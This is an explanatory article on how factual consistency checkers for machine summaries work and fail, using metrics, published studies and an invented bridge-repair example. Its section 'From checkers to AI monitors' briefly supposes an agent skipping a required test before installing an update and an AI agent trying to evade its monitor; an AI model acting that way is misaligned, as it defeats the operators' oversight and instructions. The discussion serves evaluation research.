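# What Factual Consistency Metrics for Summaries Reveal About Automated Monitors

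## What is a factual consistency checker, and why compare it with an AI monitor?

A factual consistency checker is a program that reads a source text and a machine-written summary of it, and scores how well the source supports the summary. Researchers have built and tested such programs since about 2019. They include entailment models, which predict whether the summary follows from the source; question-answering checkers, which compare the answers they find in the two texts; and LLM judges, which are general language models prompted for a verdict.

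The need for checkers arose when summarization shifted from extractive to abstractive systems. An extractive system copies sentences from the source, which leaves it little room to misstate anything. An abstractive system writes new sentences, which can be fluent but include claims that aren't in the source. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, compared 200 abstractive summaries of news articles with the articles and found factual inconsistencies in 60. One article praised a schoolteacher for tackling a student who had opened fire, but its summary described the teacher as the one who opened fire.

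Newer models rarely make such bad errors, but a summary's fluency is still poor evidence that the source supports it. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers rated human summaries and those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while those two models scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. In late 2025, Vectara, a company that sells a checker, ran it on summaries of more than 7,700 articles. The checker flagged over 10% of the summaries by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, and 13.6% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. These percentages are only as accurate as the checker.

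### A summary that drops a condition

Most of what follows uses one invented example. The source reads: "The council approved the bridge repair on Tuesday, seven votes to two. Work will begin in May if the state releases funds." The summary reads: "The council approved the repair. Work will begin in May."

The summary makes two claims, and the source supports the first. Leaving out the day and the vote count is not an error here, because a checker assesses only what the summary states. The second claim is unsupported because work in May is conditional in the source, and the summary leaves out the condition. Every word of the summary appears in the source in the same order, so the error comes entirely from the omitted words.

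This is a recognized type of mistake. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists "omission of qualifiers" among its summary errors and gives changing "may acquire" to "will acquire" as an example. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for LLM judges with six questions about certainty, such as whether the summary presents something as definite when it is conditional in the source.

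### Support, truth and two kinds of error

A source supports a claim if the source alone is enough to establish it, so judging support requires only the source and the claim. Suppose the state did release the money, and crews arrived at the bridge in the first week of May. "Work will begin in May" would have turned out true but would still be unsupported, because nobody could have learned it from the source. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, call a summary with true but added information "accurate but inconsistent". *TRUE* (2022), which compares checkers on 11 datasets, adopts the same strict rule because judging truth in the world depends on what the judge knows and believes.

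Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) questioned the strict rule in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, arguing that a summarizer may add background knowledge if the result is true and makes a better summary. In one of their examples, an article about a London mayoral election never mentions the year, but both the human summary and a model's summary correctly give it as 2016. However, over 90% of the material that the systems in their study added from outside the article was wrong, which was a practical reason for strictness at the time.

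That reason is weaker for models that know more, and the choice of rule can change whether human or model summaries look better. Liu and colleagues tested this on a dataset for turning scientific papers into news stories, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms. Human summaries scored below the average of the five models when only the source counted as evidence, but recovered when outside knowledge also counted. The strict rule still seems better for testing checkers, because whether the source supports a claim is a question that can be answered. But a claim marked "unsupported" under that rule may still be true.

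Maynez and colleagues also gave the field its usual division of errors into intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic error misrepresents material from the source, while an extrinsic error adds material that the source never mentions. In the mayoral example, "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is an intrinsic error, because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not say he had held it. The first name "Nigel" is an extrinsic error, because it appears nowhere in the article.

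Three annotators per summary marked such errors in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the machine summaries contained at least one error of either kind. Intrinsic errors appeared in 17% to 20% of them and extrinsic errors in 63% to 72%. Of the BBC's own summary sentences, 77% also contained at least one error. Journalists had written these sentences as introductions, which often included facts that the rest of the article did not repeat, so systems trained on such pairs also learn to add facts that are not in the article.

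Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, used the same two names but defined them differently. In their survey, an intrinsic error contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their example is a report of an earthquake in northern Italy with no immediate word of casualties. A summary that puts the earthquake in central Italy makes an intrinsic error, and one that adds seven deaths makes an extrinsic error.

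The two schemes agree on clear cases like these, but not on the bridge example. "Work will begin in May" misuses material from the source, so Maynez and colleagues would call the error intrinsic. But nothing in the source contradicts the claim that work will begin in May, so the error is extrinsic under the survey's definition. Anyone comparing how often two papers report each kind of error has to check their definitions first. The words "contradiction" and "addition" avoid some of the confusion, though a dropped condition fits neither well.

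### Why researchers gave up on word overlap

Before checkers existed, the standard automatic score for a summary was ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a machine summary shares with a human-written reference summary. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Its score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the machine summary's words that appear in the reference and the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the machine summary.

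Suppose the human reference for the bridge story is "The council approved the repair. Work will begin in May if the state pays." It has 14 words. The faulty summary has 10, all of which appear in the reference, so its score is 2 × 10 / (10 + 14), or 0.83. A faithful summary in different words might be "Councillors backed mending the bridge, starting in May should state money arrive." Only 4 of its 12 words match, so its score is 2 × 4 / (12 + 14), or 0.31, much lower than the faulty summary's.

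*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), which introduced the question-answering checker QAGS, identifies two defects in ROUGE. It needs a human reference, which nobody has for a new document, and its score can stay high when a small change of wording reverses or distorts a fact. Measuring overlap with the source instead would remove the need for a reference, but the score could still hide a factual error. In the bridge example, all 10 words of the faulty summary occur in the source, compared with 5 of the 12 in the faithful one.

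Measurements on real summaries agree. Kryściński and colleagues had people rate the output of 13 systems on 100 articles and correlated the ratings with ROUGE. For factual consistency the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.08, depending on the version of ROUGE, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Providing ten human references per article instead of one, which ought to have helped, brought it down to between 0.01 and 0.03. On the BBC summaries Maynez and colleagues found a somewhat higher figure for ROUGE-1, 0.20, but an entailment model reached 0.43 on the same summaries, even though its training data consisted of single sentences and not whole articles. (An early question-answering measure managed only 0.04, so replacing ROUGE was no guarantee of improvement.)

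ROUGE is still useful for checking whether a summary covers roughly the right topics. But *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) describes even that use as saturated, because modern language models write such readable summaries.

### How to score a checker

Testing a checker means comparing its verdicts with labels from people. Suppose people have labelled 100 claims, and the source fails to support 10 of them. A checker then goes through all 100, with these invented results:

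| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Supported claims | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The *detection rate* is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags: 6 of 10, or 60%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of supported claims that it flags: 9 of 90, or 10%. *Balanced accuracy* combines them. If $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

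$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{d + (1 - f)}{2},$$

which here is (60% + 90%) / 2, or 75%.

This checker's ordinary accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 87%. A program that never flags anything would score 90%, though its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as for coin-tossing. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for this reason. In the six datasets they collected, the share of consistent summaries runs from under 7% to over 90%, so the ordinary accuracy of a program that approved everything would vary just as widely.

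The *base rate* is the share of bad items among everything checked, which is 10% in the table. Balanced accuracy is designed not to depend on it, but anyone acting on flags has to take it into account. Of the 15 flags above, 6 are right, or 40%. If half the claims were unsupported and the checker's error rates stayed the same, it would raise 30 correct flags and 5 false ones, so 86% of its flags would be right, although its balanced accuracy would still be 75%.

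Most checkers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold below which a claim is flagged. A higher threshold catches more unsupported claims but raises more false alarms. To avoid depending on one threshold, many papers report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots this trade-off across all thresholds. The AUC equals the probability that the checker scores a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

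Older papers tend to report *correlation with human scores*, which measures how closely the checker's scores rise and fall with people's ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers can compute it over individual summaries or over whole systems, using each system's average. A system-level correlation may be good enough for ranking summarizers, but *TRUE* objects that it does not tell a user how far to trust the verdict on a single text. It can also overstate how well a metric ranks systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compared only pairs of systems whose ROUGE scores were as close as they usually are in practice, and found that the correlation with human judgements of summary quality fell to nearly zero.

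Papers differ on which class they call positive. Laban and colleagues call a *consistent* summary the positive case, so their "true positive rate" is the share of consistent summaries that pass. *TRUE* treats *inconsistent* text as the thing to detect. For the table above, the "true positive rate" is 90% by one convention and 60% by the other. Balanced accuracy and AUC are the same under both, but readers need to check the paper's definitions to interpret any figure with "positive" or "negative" in its name.

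### From checkers to AI monitors

An AI monitor is a model that reads records of another AI system's behaviour and flags what a person should look at or a system should block. Like a checker, it compares two things that ought to agree and decides whether to raise a flag. A checker compares a summary with its source, while a monitor might compare what an agent did or reported with its instructions and the results of its commands. An agent can also drop a condition, as the summary did in the bridge example. An operator might tell it to install an update on Friday if the tests pass, and the agent might install it on Friday without running them. People rely on both kinds of program because they cannot read everything themselves. Sometimes the two jobs nearly merge. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a monitor at the AI company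 Anthropic that summarizes records of AI systems operating computers. If one of its summaries drops a condition, someone who reads only that summary won't know about the condition, just like someone who reads only the two sentences about the bridge.

Still, the similar structure of the two tasks is only a reason to expect similar failures, and that expectation needs testing because the tasks may differ in several ways. A summary's source is complete and fixed, while a monitor's record may lack the event that matters. Whether a source supports a claim depends only on those two texts, but whether an action breaks a rule may depend on permissions, context or intent that appear in neither the rule nor the record. Summarizers do not ordinarily try to get past a checker, but an AI agent might know about its monitor and try to evade it. Serious violations may also be far rarer than unsupported claims,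 in which case a monitor with the same error rates as a checker would have a larger share of false alarms among its flags. Finally, much of the evidence on checkers comes from small models built for that task, whereas a monitor may be a much more capable general model with different weaknesses.

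## How do entailment and question-answering checkers work?

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise establishes the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is "The council approved the bridge repair on Tuesday", a good model classifies "The council approved the repair" as established, "The council rejected the repair" as contradicted, and "The mayor opposed the repair" as neither. A checker counts both of the last two classes as errors.

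By 2019, entailment models seemed ready to check summaries. Researchers had built large datasets of labelled sentence pairs to train them, chiefly SNLI, which uses image captions, and MultiNLI, which covers several kinds of text. The best models came close to human accuracy on both.

### Early attempts to rank summaries

A summarizer can produce several candidate summaries of the same article. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested whether an entailment model could pick out a correct one. They scored a summary $S$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ against a source $D$ as

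$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j),$$

where $N(d, s_j)$ is the model's probability that source sentence $d$ establishes summary sentence $s_j$. Each summary sentence gets the score of its best source sentence, and the summary gets the average.

In one study, researchers tested whether five entailment models could pick out correct summaries of 107 news articles. Each article had five candidate summaries, and people had judged at least one correct and at least one incorrect. The summarizer's first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles, and a random choice would have been incorrect for 50.7%. Decomposable attention, the oldest of the five models, did no better than random, at 51.4%. ESIM, a somewhat stronger model, chose an incorrect summary for 39.3% of the articles, and BERT, the strongest, for 28.0%. The researchers then used ESIM to rerank summaries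 of 100 new articles, because they did not have BERT available at that point. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, since reranking fixed 11 summaries and spoiled 14. That difference is too small to show that ESIM did harm, but it clearly didn't help.

Falke and colleagues ran a simpler test and got similar results. They collected 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and counted how often a model failed to prefer the correct one. BERT failed on 35.9% of them and ESIM on 32.4%, compared with 16.1% for people. In one source sentence, a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection the day after he died. In the incorrect summary sentence, the home was "built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this incorrect sentence a probability of at least 96%, probably because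 nearly all its words come from the source sentence.

Their examples of summarizer errors also include a real error like the one in the bridge summary. An article described what would happen if a federal judge approved new police training materials. The summary left out the "if" and reported the approval as fact.

### FactCC: training on errors made by rules

One remedy was to train a model on the mistakes that summarizers make. Nobody had enough labelled summaries for this, so Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, manufactured them. They drew sentences at random from news articles, which gave them claims that the article supports by definition. Translating a sentence into another language and back gave a paraphrase, which they also labelled as supported. To make unsupported claims they applied four rules:

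- replace a name with another name from the same article
- replace a number or date with another from the same article
- replace a pronoun with a different one
- add or remove "not".

FactCC is a BERT model trained to read a whole article together with one summary sentence and classify the sentence as consistent or inconsistent. Its training set has just over a million examples, about half of them unsupported. Its developers duplicated or deleted words at random, without changing the labels, so that the model would tolerate clumsy machine-generated text.

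Kryściński and colleagues labelled 503 summary sentences by hand, and FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2% on them. The same BERT model reached 51.5% after training on MultiNLI and 52.1% after training on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The comparison somewhat favours FactCC, because the researchers removed every example in the "neither" class before training the other two models, so their training data contained no claims that merely lack support.

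FactCC's training data has a similar gap. The replacement names and numbers come from the article, so the data contains many rearranged facts but no invented ones. That may be why FactCC did poorly on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled, where most errors are additions. Laban and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy there at 57.6%, compared with 75.9% on FactCC's own test set. None of the rules removes a condition, either. The random deletions may also do harm, since deleting the wrong word can change a fact without changing the label.

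Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved summaries that violate common sense. People spot such errors easily, but they are hard to generate with rules. FactCC also missed errors that depend on more than one summary sentence, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person in the previous sentence.

A second version of the model, FactCCX, also highlights the passage of the article that bears on the claim and the part of the claim that looks wrong. Crowd workers who saw the highlights finished 21% faster and agreed more, with Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) rising from 0.16 to 0.25. Some of the extra agreement may have come from workers all following the same highlights.

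### SummaC: comparing sentence with sentence

FactCC compares each claim with the whole article because, as its developers argued, a claim may draw on several source sentences. SummaC, by Laban and colleagues, goes back to comparing single sentences. Its simpler version, SummaC-ZS ("zero-shot", meaning that it needs no training of its own), has four steps:

1. Split the source into $M$ sentences and the summary into $N$ sentences.
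2. Run an entailment model on all $M \times N$ pairs, and record the probability that the source sentence establishes the summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest of these probabilities.
4. Average them over the summary.

In their own example, the source has four sentences and the summary three, which gives 12 scores:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
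|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The highest values in the columns are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The 0.04 indicates that the third summary sentence is unsupported. An entailment model that received the whole article and summary at once gave an entailment probability of 0.91 and missed the error.

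One accidental high score is enough for SummaC-ZS to rate an unsupported sentence highly. The second version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses every score in a column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges and applies a learned weight to each count. With five ranges instead of 50, the counts for the first column above would be 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1, because two scores are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. The weights come from training on 10,000 of FactCC's rule-made examples. SummaC-Conv then averages the summary sentences' scores, as SummaC-ZS does.

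When SummaC-Conv appeared in 2021, it had the highest balanced accuracy, 74.4%, on its developers' collection of six datasets, though later checkers have done better. SummaC-ZS reached 72.1%, and QuestEval, the best earlier checker, reached 69.4%.

Laban and colleagues explained the earlier failures as a mismatch: the models had trained on pairs of sentences, and researchers then used them on whole documents. To test this they ran SummaC-ZS on units of different sizes. One entailment model had trained only on MultiNLI, and the other also on VitaminC, a dataset of closely similar examples in which a small difference changes the right answer. The balanced accuracies were:

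| Unit of source | Unit of summary | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole text | Sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

The MultiNLI column fits the explanation well. The explanation would account for the MultiNLI model's near-chance result in the FactCC experiment, where the model had to read whole articles. But size has almost no effect in the last column, so better training data can remove most of the problem without any splitting.

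The mismatch also can't explain the first failure, because Falke and colleagues were already comparing sentences with sentences, using the same formula as SummaC-ZS. The more likely cause is the weakness of the older entailment models, since SummaC-ZS itself scores only 56.9% when it uses one of them, decomposable attention.

### How an average can hide an error

Both versions of SummaC end by averaging, which has an awkward consequence. Suppose that the two sentences of the bridge summary have best scores of 0.95 and 0.70. The average is 0.825. Now append a sentence copied from the source, "The council approved the bridge repair on Tuesday, seven votes to two", which scores 0.99. The new average is

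$$\frac{0.95 + 0.70 + 0.99}{3} = 0.88.$$

The summary still contains its error, but its score has gone up. With a threshold of 0.85, it would fail before the addition and pass after it. Five copied sentences would raise the average to 0.94, and adding more would bring it arbitrarily close to 0.99.

Taking the minimum instead of the average would prevent this, since the lowest score stays at 0.70 however many good sentences surround it. But when Laban and colleagues tried the minimum in SummaC-ZS, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%, probably because entailment scores are noisy and a single wrongly low score can get a faithful summary flagged. If each supported sentence independently had a 5% chance of such a score, a faithful ten-sentence summary would have about a 40% chance of a false alarm. A user who has the individual sentence scores can look at those instead of combining them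 into one number.

### Later training data and long sources

Most later entailment checkers keep the basic comparison but change the training data. UniEval, by Zhong and colleagues (2022), turns evaluation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claim is consistent with a document, and uses the probability of "yes" as its score. Like FactCC, it trains on automatically altered text. AlignScore, by Zha and colleagues (2023), trains on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase detection and fact verification. Its developers recast all seven as judging whether one text contains the information in another. MiniCheck, by Tang and colleagues (2024), trains on documents and claims that GPT-4 wrote, and many of its examples require the model to combine facts from several sentences.

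Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, compared MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, with two models that have 11 billion each. One, from the *TRUE* project, was trained on six entailment and fact-checking datasets. The other, TrueTeacher, was trained on machine-written summaries labelled by a language model. On small pieces of news summaries, MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 70.4%, TrueTeacher 68.9% and the *TRUE* model 61.4%. The training data therefore seem to matter at least as much as size. However, the comparison used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every model, and TrueTeacher was slightly ahead by AUC.

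These models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long sources have to be split. AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), without breaking up sentences. It scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores. A source of 2,800 tokens would give about eight chunks, so a three-sentence summary would need about 24 comparisons. Chunks preserve more context than single sentences do, because a chunk will usually include the noun a source pronoun refers to and any condition in the next sentence that limits a statement.

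### What entailment checkers miss by construction

A better model could avoid some of the failures above, including the bridge error. The condition is in the same source sentence as the statement about May, so SummaC will give the claim a low score if its entailment model handles "if" correctly.

Other failures come from the method itself and would remain even with a perfect model. Suppose the source had put the condition in a separate sentence: "Work will begin in May. That date depends on the state releasing funds." SummaC-ZS would match the summary's "Work will begin in May" with the identical source sentence and give it a nearly perfect score. It would also score the summary against the second sentence, but it keeps only the highest score. The same happens when an article corrects an earlier statement, or quotes a false claim and then refutes it. Chunks longer than a sentence can keep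 a claim together with nearby qualifications, but a long report can easily have a claim on page 2 and its exceptions on page 30.

SummaC could in principle use the entailment model's probability of contradiction to find such conflicts. When Laban and colleagues added this probability to SummaC-Conv, balanced accuracy fell from 74.4% to 74.0% with their best entailment model and rose from 72.6% to 73.0% with the MultiNLI model. Their datasets may contain few errors of this type, so these results don't show whether the probability would help detect them.

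Sentence-by-sentence comparison also produces false alarms. "The council approved a repair that could start in May" is a fair summary of the bridge story, but a checker needs both source sentences to confirm it. Finally, a checker that reads summary sentences one at a time cannot tell what a pronoun refers to. In the summary "The state has promised the money. It approved the repair on Tuesday", the second sentence wrongly credits the state with the council's decision, but it matches the source well when read alone.

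### QAGS: comparing answers

Question-answering checkers compare answers instead of sentences. QAGS, the checker from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, works as follows:

1. Choose ten names and noun phrases from the summary as candidate answers.
2. Have a language model write ten questions for each candidate, using the summary as context.
3. Remove duplicates, very short questions and questions that the answering model cannot answer, and keep the 20 most probable of the rest.
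4. Have a second model answer each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. It can also return "no answer".
5. Score each pair of answers by the words they share, and average over the questions.

In one of its examples, a rugby report credits Joel Moon with his first try of the season, while the summary credits Kevin Sinfield. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" has a different answer in each text, so it scores 0. Answers that partly match get partial credit, calculated the same way as ROUGE-1. The one-word answer "Friday" and the two-word answer "Friday afternoon" share one word, so they score 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67.

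For the bridge story, QAGS might produce these four questions. The scores ignore the word "the":

| Question | Answer from source | Answer from summary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the repair? | the council | the council | 1 |
| What did the council approve? | the bridge repair | the repair | 0.67 |
| What will begin in May? | work | work | 1 |
| When will work begin? | May | May | 1 |

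The average score is 0.92, and the only deduction is for the first claim, which the source supports. The checker misses the dropped condition because the answer to "When will work begin?" is "May" in both texts. If the summary had given the month as June, the differing answers would have revealed the error.

The QAGS paper also reports a manual check of 400 questions and their answers on BBC summaries. Nearly 9% of the questions made no sense. For 32.5% of the questions, the answering model gave a wrong answer from the article even though the article contained the right one, compared with 1.75% for the summary. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but shared too few words to count as a match. For example, "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" were both correct answers to where archaeologists had found some mummified birds, but they scored 0. Many low QAGS scores must therefore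 come from the checker's mistakes.

### FEQA, QuestEval and QAFactEval

FEQA, which appeared in the same year as QAGS, also takes its questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the source. QuestEval generates questions from both texts. Questions from the summary test whether the source supports it, and questions from the source test whether the summary covers the important content. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) objected in *QAFactEval* that the second set mixes consistency with relevance. In the bridge story, a question about the vote count has no answer in the summary, but omitting the count is not an error.

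QAFactEval resulted from a systematic search for the best version of each component. It uses all noun phrases as candidate answers and a trained model to judge how similar two answers are in meaning. It also filters out questions that the summary itself can't answer and, as a penalty, gives a score of 0 when the answering model finds no answer in the source.

Suppose a summary says "The state approved the repair" when the source says the council approved it. A checker might generate the question "What did the state approve?", which the source doesn't answer. A model that has to answer anyway would probably return "the bridge repair", which matches the summary, and the error would pass. The penalty is meant to catch such errors, but it can also lower the score of a correct claim. In one of the paper's examples, the summary correctly states that a band will perform two shows, but the answering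 model wrongly classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so the claim scored 0.

Fabbri and colleagues replaced one component at a time and measured balanced accuracy on validation data, where the full checker reached 77.5%:

| Change | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask only about named people, places and the like | 66.4% |
| Use a smaller question writer with shorter questions | 67.0% |
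| Remove both the filter and the penalty | 67.4% |
| Require answers to match exactly | 68.4% |
| Use other answering models | 75.7% to 77.4% |

All the answering models in this comparison shared one separate model that decided whether a question had an answer. The test therefore shows that the wording of the answers matters little once that decision is right, and the penalty shows how much the decision matters. So the last row doesn't necessarily conflict with the hand check of QAGS, where wrong answers from the article were the largest problem.

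The best question generator produced long questions, averaging about 17 tokens against 10 for the others, and copied most of the words from the summary. Longer questions make it clearer which event they refer to. They also bring the method close to entailment, because a question that repeats nearly a whole summary sentence has an answer only if the source supports nearly all of it.

Entailment and question-answering checkers make partly different mistakes. When Fabbri and colleagues combined QAFactEval with SummaC-Conv and trained the combination on human labels, it reached 79.5% balanced accuracy on the test data, against 77.8% for QAFactEval alone. Question-answering checkers are much slower, though. Laban and colleagues timed three checkers on one graphics processor and found that QuestEval, which uses question answering, processed 23 documents a minute, while SummaC processed about 430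 and FactCC 13,900.

### Can the questions show where the error is?

Developers of question-answering checkers have often presented interpretability as an advantage. If a question has different answers in the summary and the source, the phrase used to generate it should be the error. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) were the first to test this systematically, in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*. They measured how well QuestEval and QAFactEval identified unsupported noun phrases, using 346 news summaries in which people had marked each word the source does not support.

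For comparison they included a trivial program that flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary that does not occur in the source. They also included DAE, an entailment checker that judges grammatical links between words. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged phrases that are really unsupported with the share of unsupported phrases that the program flags. It covers only phrases that both question-answering checkers had actually assessed, which is generous to them:

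| Program | BBC summaries, first set | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | BBC summaries, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Simple word matching did better than both question-answering checkers on all three sets. The first set has only 46 summaries, so its figures are rough, but the other two have 150 each and show the same result. On the first set, however, QuestEval and QAFactEval clearly beat the two simpler programs at judging whole summaries.

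The main reason is that questions inherit errors from the summary. One summary read "For the past 15 years, I have been collecting matchbox labels", and the source supported the labels but not the 15 years. To check the labels, a checker asks "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The source doesn't mention anything collected for 15 years, so the right response is "no answer", and the checker flags the labels. It is right that the summary contains an error, but it flags the wrong phrase. Such mistakes hardly affect the verdict on the whole summary, because a question can only inherit an error from a summary that already contains one.

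The generated questions often inherit errors from the summary. For summaries with at least one error, Kamoi and colleagues found inherited errors in 45% of QAFactEval's questions on the CNN and Daily Mail set, and in 99% on the second BBC set, where each summary is a single sentence. The rates for QuestEval, which generates shorter questions, were 26% and 48%.

They also compared how often the checkers correctly passed supported phrases. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval passed 92.8% of them when the question had inherited no error and 65.4% when it had inherited an addition (information from outside the source). On the second BBC set, QuestEval's rates were 56.0% and 30.5%, but QAFactEval's were almost equal, at 65.4% and 63.8%. Inherited errors can't fully explain the wrong flags, because QAFactEval flagged about a third of the supported phrases in that set even when the question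 had inherited no error.

Kamoi and colleagues replaced QAFactEval's automatic questions with 2,186 of their own, written in short, medium and long versions for 150 summaries. None of the three lengths improved the metric's ability to locate errors. Short questions repeat fewer of the summary's errors but are often ambiguous. For a summary about floods in Cambridgeshire, "Where was there heavy rain?" has several correct answers in the source, including Norfolk and Lincolnshire. Long questions remove the ambiguity but repeat the errors. Choosing the best question for each phrase did help, but that requires knowing in advance which phrases are wrong. The researchers concluded that designers should prefer entailment checkers.

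Cattan and colleagues keep the questions but make them much smaller. They break a summary into question-and-answer pairs that each express one relation between a verb and a participant, with "someone" or "something" in place of the other details. If a summary wrongly states that a man died of measles, one pair is "Who died? A man" and another is "How someone died? From measles". Because of the placeholders, a question is unlikely to inherit an error from the rest of the summary. An entailment model or a language model then checks whether the source supports each pair, so the method no longer depends on matching two answers. For the bridge summary, the model would check whether the source supports "When will something begin? In May", and it could answer no because of the condition. On news summaries, the best model, GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of only 75.7%.

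### What question-answering checkers miss by construction

QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions only about names and noun phrases. Kamoi and colleagues found that about 26% of the unsupported words in the summaries they studied were outside these phrases, and most of these words were prepositions, verbs and auxiliary verbs such as "have". QAFactEval's filter also removed the questions for about 30% of the noun phrases, so it did not check those phrases.

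These gaps are less serious than they look for judging a whole summary, because an error outside the noun phrases can still end up in a question. If a summary wrongly says that the council rejected the repair, no question will have "rejected" as its answer. But the question "What did the council reject?" repeats the error and has no answer in the source, so a checker with an answerability penalty will lower the score.

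A dropped condition is harder to detect than a wrong word. "Work will begin in May" contains no wrong word that could carry over into a question, and questions generated only from the summary are unlikely to mention state funds. QuestEval also generates questions from the source, and one of these could be "What must the state release?", which can be answered from the source but not from the summary. But the same is true of a question about the vote count, which the summary may leave out without any error. Both omissions lower the score in the same way, and comparing answers doesn't show which one changes the meaning.

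## How do language models judge consistency, and what must they be shown?

An LLM judge receives the source, the summary and an instruction in one prompt, and writes its verdict as text. It needs no special training for the task. Because it can read the whole source at once, it can in principle connect a statement on one page with a condition on another. How well it does this depends on the model, the instruction and the material included in the prompt.

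### Prompts, examples and split claims

The simplest method is to ask the model for a verdict. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a short prompt that does this for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt defines a hallucination as information that the article doesn't support, and asks for a reason and the exact unsupported words, or "none". For the bridge summary, a good answer would quote "Work will begin in May" and explain that, according to the source, this depends on state funds. A person can check this answer against the source much more easily than a score alone.

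Other prompts ask for a score, often from 1 to 5. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, so researchers can average the five scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.6, "4" 0.3 and "3" 0.1, the weighted average is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3, or 4.5. This average can distinguish between two summaries that would both have received a 5.

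*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used such scores and also asked models which of two summaries was better. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

A prompt can also include worked examples, which are sources and claims with the correct verdicts. An example in which a claim drops an "if", with the verdict "unsupported", would tell the model to treat dropped conditions as errors. (Adding examples can also change how judges rank on a benchmark.)

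Another procedure splits a summary into small claims and judges each one separately. A model may first rewrite the claims to make sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with "the council". The summary passes only if every claim passes, so one false alarm fails it, as when SummaC takes the minimum score. Splitting can also introduce errors. For example, a summary may correctly say that work will begin in May if the state pays, but the splitting step may drop the condition and produce "Work will begin in May". The judge will then flag a claim that the summary never made.

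*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten judges on 12 test sets, with and without GPT-4.1 first splitting the claims. The average scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.5 points out of 100. The items were already individual claims, so splitting may matter more for whole summaries.

### FaithLens: a small model trained to judge and explain

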